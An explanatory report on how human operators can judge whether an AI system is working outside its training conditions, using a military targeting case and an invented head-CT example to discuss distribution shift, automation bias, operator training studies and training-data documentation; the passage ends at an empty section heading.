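# How human operators judge whether an AI system is working in the conditions it was trained for

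## What the operator has to judge, and what the judgement requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, the operator, supervises an AI system and can accept its output or, when it goes wrong, override the output or stop the system. Most AI systems in use today learn from examples and tend to work well on cases that resemble them. The kinds of cases, equipment, places and times in the examples make up the system's training conditions. The deployment environment is the setting where people use the system, with its own inputs, equipment, staff and network connections. When the deployment environment differs from the training conditions, accuracy can fall a long way while the outputs look much as they did before, and organisations commonly expect the operator to notice.

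The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the test in December 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when it looked for one surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor with a slanting view. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

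Simpson did not say how many images were tested or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so his remarks do not show which change reduced accuracy. Even so, his rough figures show how badly stated confidence can mislead. An operator who relied on it would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were. This kind of confidence figure comes from the same learned patterns as the answer, so it is a poor check on them. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, also reports a drop in accuracy for Maven, a military targeting system. Its object recognition was roughly 60 percent accurate overall and below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts scored 84 percent overall.

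### How a model learns, and where its accuracy holds

The following example and its figures are invented. A company trains a tool to detect bleeding in CT scans of the head, using scans from three city hospitals. A rural emergency department then starts to use it. The operator is the emergency doctor on duty, who sees each scan with the tool's verdict and a probability. At night there is no radiologist in the building.

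*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes training such a tool as estimating P(Y|X), the probability of an annotation Y (here "bleeding" or "no bleeding") given an image X. The developers start with scans that experts have labelled. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes a probability for each scan, and the training procedure compares this with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The procedure goes through the whole collection many times. Nobody writes a rule for what blood looks like, so the weights come to encode whatever patterns in the pixels separated the labelled bleeds from the other scans. Some of those patterns may come from the three hospitals' scanners and be unrelated to blood.

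Developers usually hold back some of the labelled scans as a test set and measure accuracy on them after training. This estimates accuracy on further scans of the same kind from the same hospitals. Castro and colleagues point out that people often assume the estimate also holds for new clinical data, and that differences between the laboratory and the clinic often make this assumption false. If nothing limits those differences, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor. They add that when developers return to the same test set over many rounds of improvement, information leaks from it into training and the reported accuracy drifts upward. They also note that scans in use come without correct answers. The rural doctor may learn what was really there only days later, from the hospital that took over the patient, or may never find out.

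The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, distinguishes two properties of a training set. A set is sound if every item is a legitimate example of an input, and complete if the items cover all the inputs that can occur. Soundness is easier to achieve. For example, the scans from the city hospitals may all be good head CTs even if hardly any of them show farm injuries. Completeness is out of reach in practice, because examples of rare events are hard to gather and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated. Developers therefore make trade-offs, and the remaining gaps are hard to find. Some mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use is normal, and the operator has to judge whether it matters for the case at hand.

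### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It takes several forms, which an operator would notice in different ways, if at all.

In a covariate shift, the inputs, P(X), change while the relation between input and correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. If the rural department has an older scanner that produces thicker slices and noisier images, for example, an expert would still label the scans exactly as before. The tool can fail, however, because it learned that relation only for the sort of images it had seen. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, class changes of scanner, imaging protocol and patient group as covariate shifts. The shift can also happen without anyone moving the tool. *CheXstray* (2022),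 a paper on monitoring medical imaging AI, lists software and equipment updates among the common causes. The Air Force's change of angle is also a covariate shift, since viewing a missile from above changes the image but not the correct label.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common each correct answer is. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, defines it as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the range of images that a given condition produces, stays the same. Suppose the tool catches 90 percent of bleeds and correctly clears 90 percent of scans without one, in both the city and the rural department. In the city, 200 of every 1,000 scanned patients have a bleed. The tool flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so 180 of its 260 alarms are real, or 69 percent. The rural department scans many people after minor falls, and only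 50 in 1,000 have a bleed. There the tool flags 45 real bleeds and 95 healthy patients, so only 32 percent of its alarms are real. The tool has not changed, but an alarm is less than half as likely to be real as in the city. A clear result is safer in the rural department, where the tool misses 5 bleeds among 860 cleared scans, compared with 20 among 740 in the city.

Concept shift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. Where people assign the label by reading the image, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. The survey's example is a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that readers might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In the CT example, the city radiologists marked only fresh bleeding as positive. The rural department also wants to know about old blood, because the nearest neurosurgeon is two hours away and an old bleed can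 change the decision to transfer a patient. When the tool clears a scan with a three-week-old bleed, its answer is right by the city's definition but wrong by the department's.

Moving a model to a new setting often brings several shifts at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on research-quality brain scans of mostly older patients and then used on scans from weaker clinical scanners. The image quality, the patients' ages, how their brains look and the frequency of the various tumours all change.

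The operator needs to know which shift has occurred, because the remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a light recalibration of the outputs can often correct for prevalence shift, but can do serious harm if the real cause is a change in the images. In the figures above, the share of scans with an alarm falls from 26 percent in the city to 14 percent in the country. This could be because bleeds are rarer there, or because of a scanner whose images cause the tool to miss bleeds. The doctor should doubt the alarms in the first case and the clear results in the second.

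### What the operator needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and give four conditions for a person to achieve it. The operator needs causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The rural doctor has it if she can disregard the tool and order a second reading, and lacks it if the stop button does not work. She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation she is deciding in, and self-control, which is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues mention operators who have to file a report after each override and may therefore let an output stand that they know they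 could not easily explain away.

Two of the resources the job demands, technical literacy and knowledge of the training data, fall under epistemic access. Technical literacy means understanding how a system learns and fails well enough to predict where it will be unreliable. Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, lists correct interpretation of the output among the things an operator must be able to do, but does not mention the input. Sterz and colleagues consider understanding the input equally important. A doctor who knows precisely what a probability of 0.8 means may still misjudge whether to rely on it if she does not know that the training set contained no scans from a machine like hers.

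The remaining resource is attention, which falls under self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Such oversight fails even if the person knows everything about the vehicles. They add that epistemic access often depends on self-control, which seems right, because the doctor's knowledge of scanners helps only while she is paying attention.

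Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself, works against both. Sterz and colleagues regard it as most likely with a system that is usually right, since it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Doctors are therefore least inclined to check a tool that has worked well for a year, even when a scanner update the day before may have caused a distribution shift.

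The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues have not tested them on operators. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because a factory robot and a hiring tool require different amounts of knowledge. How much literacy, knowledge and attention an operator needs therefore has to be determined from evidence about people at work. They also report a fundamental objection to human oversight, which is that organisations often introduce an AI system because it is supposed to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. However, they also cite studies in which operators did identify erroneous outputs.

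### One scan and many scans

A person who sees one case at a time will miss some of the evidence for a mismatch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers, and their examples include detecting bleeding in head CT. In real-time oversight, a radiologist checks individual outputs and corrects them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers follow the tool over weeks and across patients, and can have it recalibrated, retrained or suspended. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts, mostly through reports and audits. These layers are roles, and one person may fill several. In a small department, the few doctors who check individual outputs may well have the systemic role too, or nobody may have it.

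From a single scan, the doctor can detect a covariate shift that is visible in the image, such as thick slices or streaks from a metal implant. A different setting in the scanner's software may cause the tool to make errors without changing the image in a way she would notice. She can detect a concept shift if she knows how the city radiologists defined a bleed. She cannot detect a prevalence shift, because rural scans of each kind look just like the city ones and differ only in how common they are.

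Data from many scans help, but how much they help depends on the kind of data. Roschewitz and colleagues tested two ways of comparing a batch of new images with a reference set. One compares only the distribution of the model's outputs. The other uses a separate neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and compares those. Comparing outputs worked better for shifts in disease prevalence but much worse for changes of scanner. With 250 mammography exams in the batch, it detected 25 percent of the scanner changes, while comparing the images detected at least 80 percent with every network except an untrained one. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5 percent of shifts in the proportion of women and men. A safety team that watches only the tool's alarm rate would therefore miss many of the changes a new scanner is most likely to cause.

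These results need some caution. Roschewitz and colleagues produced the shifts by resampling existing collections, and an earlier comparison on retinal images, which they cite, had found output monitoring the more accurate of the two. They also found that results depend heavily on the network that summarises the images. Batch size is a practical obstacle too, since the rural department, at eight head scans a day, would need a month to collect 250. Neither method can detect a pure concept shift, because if the images stay the same, so do the outputs. Such a shift shows up only when confirmed diagnoses come back, or when someone notices that doctors keep overriding the tool on the same sort of patient. Gaube and colleagues list such clusters of overrides among the signals for systemic oversight, which therefore depends on doctors disagreeing with the tool and recording that they did.

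Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which the operator gathers cues until they justify stepping in. The cues they name include signs of a mismatch between training and deployment. Such a cue has to be available, and the operator has to detect it and interpret it correctly. For example, an operator whose department has a twelve-year-old scanner can treat its age as a cue only if she knows that the training scanners were new. She then needs attention to connect that fact with the scan on the screen, and technical literacy to work out what it implies for the tool's output.

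An operator can err by trusting the system in conditions it wasn't trained for, or by overriding it in conditions it was trained for. A doctor who overrode the tool on every scan would never make the first error, but her patients would gain nothing from the tool. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. It is an empirical question whether an operator who has technical literacy, knows the training data and pays attention can tell a match from a mismatch, and how often she will err in each direction.

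## What technical knowledge the operator needs

To predict where an AI system will be unreliable, an operator needs to understand a few things about learned models, each of which helps her avoid a particular mistake. She doesn't need to be able to build a system to supervise one.

Test accuracy is an average over the test cases. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) measured how often a model that estimates the number of people in a photograph could pick the more crowded of two pictures. Its accuracy ranged from 72 to 93 percent across four sets of photographs. An operator who knows only the average will expect it on every case. For example, the rural doctor may read that the CT tool is 94 percent accurate and assume the same for a scan blurred by a restless patient's movement. The tool may do much worse on blurred scans, and the test set may have held too few of them to lower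 the average.

A classifier can report high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. It usually divides a total of 100 percent among a fixed list of answers. The animal-recognition network that Suresh and colleagues also used divides it among 1,000 categories, and can give nearly all of it to one category even when the picture belongs to none of them. The CT tool has only two answers, so it can label a scan from an unfamiliar machine "no bleeding, 97 percent". An operator who does not know this will take a high figure as a sign that the case is ordinary. A low figure is more informative, since a tool that puts bleeding at 52 percent is close to guessing.

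Models can use accidental cues, which are patterns that occur with the right answer in the training data but are otherwise unrelated to it. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) takes its title from a word that a model had learned to treat as a sign of a fake hotel review. Such a cue may work for hotels in Chicago but mislead elsewhere. In the CT example, suppose one of the city hospitals sent its most badly injured patients to one scanner. The tool could then learn to treat that scanner's image noise as a sign of bleeding, and a test on scans from the same hospitals would not expose the problem. It is therefore a mistake to assume that a system with many right answers must be responding to what an expert would look for.

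Finally, an update can make a system better on average but worse on some kinds of cases. Suppose the doctor has learned that the tool misses small bleeds near the base of the skull, so she always checks there herself. The next version finds those bleeds but misses thin ones along the side of the brain. She still checks the base of the skull out of habit, but has no habit of checking along the side.

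An operator could probably learn all of this in an hour, but it is much less certain that knowing it changes what she does when the tool is wrong.

### Experts also follow wrong advice

Suresh and colleagues gave 175 adults 22 questions on mathematics, logic and machine learning, and sorted the participants into five groups by score. The smallest group, 19 people, scored high on everything. The participants then had to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and say which of two photographs showed more people. They answered some questions alone and others with a real model's recommendation. Some recommendations came with short videos about the model's training data, its design, its accuracy on that kind of picture and the numbers behind that recommendation. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

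Working alone, people got 59 percent of the animal questions and 72 percent of the crowd questions right. With a correct recommendation, they got about 90 percent right on both. With a wrong one, they fell to 22 percent on animals and 35 percent on crowds, so many of them missed questions they would have got right alone. All five groups followed wrong recommendations. The group with the highest scores resisted them best, and did significantly better than three of the other four.

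Mathematical skill seemed to matter at least as much as knowledge of machine learning. Among people with moderate knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics coped better with wrong recommendations when they had to watch all the videos. Among people with similar mathematical skill, Suresh and colleagues found no significant difference between those with low and moderate knowledge of machine learning. Mathematical skill may matter because people need some sense of probability to understand a statement such as "51 percent against 49."

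The videos did not improve accuracy in any group. People who had watched one were more likely to follow the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. This was true even of the video on training data. The crowd-counting model had learned from one collection of photographs, and three of the four sets of crowd pictures in the experiment came from other collections, so the result suggests that information about training data may not alert operators to a mismatch. People were also no less likely to follow the model on the kinds of picture for which a video gave a lower accuracy.

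People rejected wrong recommendations more often when there was a warning sign, either a dark or blurry photograph or two probabilities that were both very low and almost equal. On the animal task, they rejected 28 percent of these recommendations, compared with 15 percent of the wrong ones that looked normal. On the crowd task, they rejected 41 percent, compared with 30 percent. When people had seen the numbers behind a recommendation with a warning sign, the groups that were stronger in mathematics tended to reject it more often and the weaker groups less often. This pattern is consistent with the idea that knowledge helps people use a confidence figure, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

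The experiment also made the task rather hard, because the videos gave accuracies between 72 and 93 percent while only half of the recommendations on screen were right. A participant who believed the video had good reason to follow the model. But operators face much the same problem after a distribution shift, when the model makes more errors than an accuracy figure from elsewhere would suggest. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers and faced no consequences for wrong ones, so people at work may take more care.

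### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

A person who knows a little about AI might overestimate her understanding and trust a system more than someone who knows nothing would. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted this from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overestimate that skill. They expected people with no background in AI to avoid its advice, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between.

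Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds to answer and part or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most of these ten rounds, participants could change their answer after seeing a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI on an index. Two quiz questions made up a fifth of the index, and the rest measured how much the person had heard about AI and whether they had programmed or used AI applications.

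The results followed the predicted curve. When the suggestion came from an AI algorithm, the estimated chance that a person would change the answer was 20 percent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

However, this does not show that a little knowledge is worse than none. The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Someone who never changed an answer would appear to have no automation bias, even though they rejected every useful correction. The index also measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it. The quiz was so hard that only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both questions fully right, so there is very little evidence about people who know the subject well.

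Horowitz and Kahn also found that when participants who had done badly in practice changed a decision after an AI suggestion, the change was right about half the time if they had little background in AI, and nearly 70 percent of the time if they had a lot. Background therefore seems to have helped the people who most needed the advice. Suresh and colleagues found that people with moderate knowledge of machine learning did not do significantly worse than people with low knowledge. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people with some exposure to AI are more willing to change their minds on its advice.

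### What happens when people receive lessons

People who differ in knowledge also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot show what effect teaching would have. Some researchers have therefore taught participants something and measured their reliance on the AI afterwards.

The most encouraging results concern lessons about the model itself. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, concluded that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately". Their experiment from the year before is closer to the operator's problem. According to the summary in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), after a brief lesson explaining that a model may perform differently on different data, people relied less on its wrong advice for out-of-distribution cases, which are inputs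 unlike those in the training data. Such a lesson could work by making people selective about when to rely on the model, or by making them distrust it everywhere, in which case they would lose its help on familiar cases.

To tell these apart, one has to look at both kinds of disagreement between a person and a system. He and colleagues used two measures for this, which one could call acceptance of good advice and resistance to bad advice:

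- acceptance of good advice = cases where the person was wrong at first and switched to the system's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right
- resistance to bad advice = cases where the person was right at first and kept that answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong

Appropriate reliance requires both to be high, and a doctor who ignores the CT tool has only the resistance.

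In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right on four questions out of six. Between two batches of six questions, about half of the participants took a tutorial on four more, which showed them the correct answers and explained why their own wrong answers were wrong. The system's advice was misleading on two of the four, so the tutorial also showed that the system could fail. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback. In the second batch, there was no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or in reliance on the system.

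They then looked at people who had misjudged their own scores in the first batch. Those who had overestimated themselves had switched to the system's answer in only 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent among people who had judged themselves correctly. After the tutorial, the overestimators' resistance to bad advice rose from 29 to 52 percent and their acceptance of good advice from 24 to 36 percent, although neither change met the study's threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated themselves, resistance to bad advice fell from 72 to 30 percent, acceptance of good advice from 68 to 45 percent, and accuracy from 73 to 55 percent.

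He and colleagues suggest that people in this last group learned how good they were and came to feel superior to the system. That could explain why they accepted good advice less often, but feeling superior should also have made them keep their own right answers, and they gave those up far more often. Chance may account for part of the change. Someone who scores higher than she guessed on six questions has often been lucky, so her next score will tend to be lower with or without a tutorial. Likewise, the scores of people who had overestimated themselves would tend to rise, making their improvement look larger than it was.

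In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried something closer to technical literacy by having people look for faults in the system. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a system that was right on eight reviews out of ten and highlighted the words that had most influenced its advice. Between two batches of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised debugging on eight more. They judged whether the advice was right, corrected misleading highlights and received feedback each time. This gave them direct practice with accidental cues. In one review, for example, the system had marked the words "Hotel" and "Monaco" as signs of a fake, though neither word is much evidence either way.

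Afterwards, people in these groups switched to the system's answer in 28 percent of disagreements, down from 34. Their acceptance of good advice fell from 38 to 30 percent, and their resistance to bad advice fell from 64 to 61 percent. They had become more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the system was more accurate than they were, this lowered their accuracy from 67 to 63 percent.

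The choice of practice cases may have contributed. Participants already underestimated the system, guessing that it had been right on about six reviews out of ten when it had been right on eight. In the practice reviews it was right on only half. A doctor who trained on a collection of the CT tool's worst errors might likewise come to ignore it. However, the evidence that debugging caused the fall is weak. He and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the changes across all four groups, including one that judged the same eight reviews without any debugging or feedback. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, since sessions averaged 51 minutes.

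Operators may also struggle to learn much from seeing which cues a model uses. Participants in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* found a tutorial on the model's cues useful, but could not understand why particular words counted as genuine or deceptive. An operator who does not know why a cue worked in the training data can hardly tell whether it will work elsewhere.

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) had more success with simpler information in *Adapting to the algorithm*. In three experiments, they told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback on their own accuracy. Comparing the two directly encouraged people to rely on the algorithm selectively. For an operator, though, the comparison is only as reliable as the algorithm's accuracy figure. If that figure comes from the three city hospitals, the comparison may lead the rural doctor to defer to the tool on scans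 she reads better than it does.

### Knowing the task

Technical literacy can help the doctor decide which of the tool's answers to doubt, but she needs subject expertise to see that a particular answer is wrong, because that requires reading the scan.

The experiment by Suresh and colleagues fits this. People were better at comparing crowds than at telling animals apart, and they rejected wrong recommendations more often on the crowd task. But even on that task they followed most of the wrong recommendations. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so skill may not fully explain the difference. By the same reasoning, an experienced radiologist should resist a wrong suggestion better than a beginner, but could still be misled at times.

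The results of Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task also suggest that people need some competence of their own before they can use information about a system's limits. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answer after an AI suggestion 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent among those who had got none right. The skilled participants followed the system about 20 percent of the time when the survey said it had gone through extensive testing "under these conditions", and 16 percent when the survey said testing was still under way. The description made little difference to participants who were bad at the task.

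Confidence in one's own skill can also do harm. In the logic experiment, people who overestimated themselves rejected advice that would have helped them. An expert who is usually right may likewise reject advice from a tool that is right more often.

In the rural department, the two kinds of knowledge are unlikely to make up for each other. The emergency doctor can spot a large bleed, but she isn't a radiologist, and the hospital wants the tool mainly for the scans she finds difficult. She cannot easily check the tool's answers on those scans by eye, so she has to rely on what she knows about the tool, and the experiments give only weak evidence that such knowledge helps.

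### What is established and what is assumed

Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has not yet changed this conclusion. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) followed eight novice machine-learning engineers who used ChatGPT to find errors in a machine-learning program. Some directed the model, while others followed its suggestions. The study describes both too much and too little reliance, although the participants had some training in the field. Eight people are too few to show how common either problem is. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues that used five three-minute videos to explain AI and show good and bad ways of using ChatGPT. People who watched them knew more about AI and felt more capable of using it than a control group that had spent the same amount of time. Neither result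 shows that they were better at recognising wrong answers, and feeling more capable might make them check less.

Of the things an operator should understand, only the first, that accuracy differs from one kind of data to another, has some experimental support as a lesson. People who learn this seem to rely less on wrong advice about unfamiliar cases, and a fair comparison of their own accuracy with the system's makes them more selective. The only evidence on confidence figures is a hint that people who are good at mathematics use them better. The one direct attempt to teach people about misleading cues did not make their reliance more appropriate. None of these experiments changed the system partway through, so they did not test whether a warning about updates helps. Teaching all of these ideas is still reasonable, because an operator who lacks them cannot interpret a warning sign. But an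 organisation should not assume that its operators can detect a mismatch after taking a course. The doctor, for example, can make only limited use of even the best-supported lesson until she knows which kinds of scan the tool learned from.

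## Finding out what the system was trained on

The rural doctor cannot look through the CT tool's training scans. The company holds them, privacy law limits who may see them, and she would not have time to go through thousands of images. She needs a description, and she is more likely to get a useful one if she, or whoever buys the tool for her hospital, asks specific questions. In *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Kostopoulos (2019) warns against thinking of data as just a collection of facts. People choose what data to collect and how to collect and organise it, and any of these choices can leave a gap. The questions below follow these choices roughly in order. The answers, like the rest of the example, are invented.

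| Question | The tool's training data | The rural department |
|---|---|---|
| What is the source? | Stored scans from routine emergency care | Routine emergency care |
| Which dates do they cover? | 2019 to 2022 | Today |
| Which places? | Three hospitals in one city | One small country hospital |
| Which equipment? | New scanners, thin slices | A twelve-year-old scanner, thick slices |
| Who or what is in them? | Adults, many with serious injuries; 20 percent have a bleed | Many people after minor falls; 5 percent have a bleed |
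| How did people label them? | One radiologist per scan, who marked only fresh bleeding | Old bleeding matters too |
| What did the developers exclude? | Children, blurred scans, patients with metal implants | All three turn up |
| What did they test separately? | Each of the three hospitals | No figure for any other hospital or for an older scanner |

The company can fill in only the middle column, and even a perfect description of the training data is not enough to make the comparison. The department has to fill in the right-hand column, because the company may never have seen the department's scanner.

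How the scans were labelled also affects what the accuracy figure means. If one radiologist labelled each scan, the figure measures how often the tool agreed with that radiologist. When both missed a small bleed, the test counted the tool's answer as correct. Labels based on a second scan or the patient's later condition would have exposed some of these errors.

Exclusions are easy to overlook because they do not lower any published figure. Developers who drop blurred scans often do so before they split the collection into training and test sets. The tool is then neither trained nor tested on blurred scans.

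If the company does not know an answer or will not give it, the doctor should treat that as a possible mismatch, since a missing answer is no evidence that scanners like hers were in the training set.

### The documents that may hold the answers

The document closest to the table is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The people who create a data set answer standard questions about it. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) summarises the topics as motivation, creation, composition, intended uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for developers choosing a data set, and Anik and Bunt note that end users typically get no information about a system's training once it is in use. A datasheet also describes a data set, not the finished product. If the CT company combined two collections and threw out a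 third of the scans, the original datasheets would no longer describe what the tool learned from.

A model card describes the model itself. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the idea, asks developers to state the intended use and to report accuracy separately for different groups of people, instruments and surroundings. Such a card would answer the last question in the table. It may not answer the others, because the paper accepts that developers cannot always describe their training data in detail and asks for only minimal information in that case. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that, in practice, model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information about the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI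 is on the Decline*, Google significantly delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include types of road, weather and time of day. A statement for the CT tool might read "adults, head CT without contrast dye, any scanner that produces at least 16 slices per rotation". An operator can check a case against this statement in seconds without knowing anything about AI. If the patient is a child, the doctor should not rely on the tool. However, the statement is the company's claim about where the tool should work, and the training data may not support all of it. For example, the rural scanner could meet the 16-slice condition even though the training set included no scans from such a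 machine.

European Union law will eventually entitle the hospital to some of the answers. Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk systems with instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must cover the training data only "when appropriate", and the wording lets companies give specifications for the input instead. A company could perhaps comply by stating a maximum slice thickness, without revealing which hospitals supplied the training scans.

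Article 13 does not bind anyone yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include a diagnostic tool. Until then, the doctor depends on medical-device law and the terms of her hospital's purchase contract.

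### How people use descriptions of training data

Anik and Bunt rewrote the datasheet format for ordinary users and showed the result to 27 people, nine of whom had experience with machine learning. Each participant read about the training data of four systems. The data for a system that advised on bail and one that recognised facial expressions had obvious faults, such as small samples and an unbalanced mix of people. The data for the other two, which assessed university applications and recognised speakers by voice, were fairly balanced.

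People trusted the systems with faulty data less, giving them a median trust score of 26.5, compared with 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. They also rated them less fair, at 17.5 compared with 22.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Experience with machine learning made no significant difference, but with groups of eight to ten people, only a large difference could have been detected. In interviews, 18 of the 27 participants named the demographic information as the most influential part. One of them imagined himself as a rejected applicant from India and reasoned that if only 1 percent of the data concerned Indians, the model might not have learned to judge people like him. The rural doctor has to reason the same way about her scanner.

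These results are encouraging, but they concern trust rather than correct judgement. Participants never saw the systems make decisions, so the study could not measure whether they would have caught the wrong ones. It also had no comparison group without explanations. The faulty and the balanced data belonged to different systems, and people may simply be warier of a system that advises on bail than of one that recognises voices. Five participants trusted the systems more merely because someone had published an explanation, and a company could gain that kind of trust with a long document that reveals very little.

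In a later study, *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) came closer to measuring judgement. They asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate the criticisms were, which suggests that the same facts can be more useful in one format than another. Finding a fault in a data set is still easier than deciding which individual outputs it has affected.

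The video on training data in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues had the opposite effect, since people who watched it became more willing to follow the model even when it was wrong. The two studies differ in many ways, but it may matter especially to an operator that Anik and Bunt's participants read about the faults directly, whereas people who watched the video had to notice for themselves that the photograph in front of them was unlike those the model had learned from. If this explains the results, a hospital should have someone compare its conditions with the training data beforehand and give doctors the outcome, for example "no scanners like ours in the training data, so check clear results yourself", rather than hand them a datasheet and expect them to draw the conclusions on shift. An emergency doctor with a patient waiting does not have the half hour or so that participants in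 the 2021 study spent on the four explanations and the questionnaires.

### Failures that no document lists

Even if the documents were complete and the doctor had read them all, failures would still surprise her, according to an argument that Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, makes about autonomous military systems. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that such a system performs as intended only if the data it collects in use are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers built and tested it on. War is harsh and changeable, and people try to deceive the system, so its data will often fall short. The system will therefore have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". He calls these known unknowns, because people can know that they will happen without knowing what they will be.

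Suppose that one head scan in 1,000 has some feature that makes the CT tool fail in a way nobody has thought of. The rural department does eight scans a day, or 2,920 a year. If the scans are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.999^2,920, or about 95 percent. The doctor can then be fairly sure that a failure will happen, but she can't predict which scan it will be or what will be odd about it.

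Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the UNIDIR report, explains that soldiers know to look out for errors found in testing, such as a targeting camera that may mistake trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt the system until after they have fired.

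Holland Michel's argument is convincing if it means that some failures will always escape testing, but the word "impossible" is too strong if it covers every failure that testing has missed. Somebody did think of the radiators, and a developer who reads about them can test for them. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a public challenge built on the same idea, in which people used their intuition to find examples that models classify wrongly with high confidence. (Google uses "known unknowns" differently, for examples on which the model itself is unsure.) Such searches reduce the number of undiscovered failures but cannot show that none remain, because no one can try every combination of patient, injury, scanner and software.

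It also applies outside war, though probably less strongly, because nobody is trying to fool the rural scanner. But new implants, unusual injuries and software updates will still produce images the developers never considered.

An operator can therefore learn two things from documentation. The first is which errors testers have already seen, such as missed bleeds near the base of the skull, so she can look for those. The second is which conditions the data did not cover. From this she can judge where further errors are more likely, though not what they will look like. This knowledge applies more widely than a list of known errors. A doctor who relies only on such a list may assume that the system works with old scanners because the list does not mention them. An operator can also fairly be expected to do only so much. Holland Michel asks how people can be accountable for a system with failure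 points that nobody could have anticipated with existing tests, and an operator cannot answer that question by reading more.

### General-purpose models

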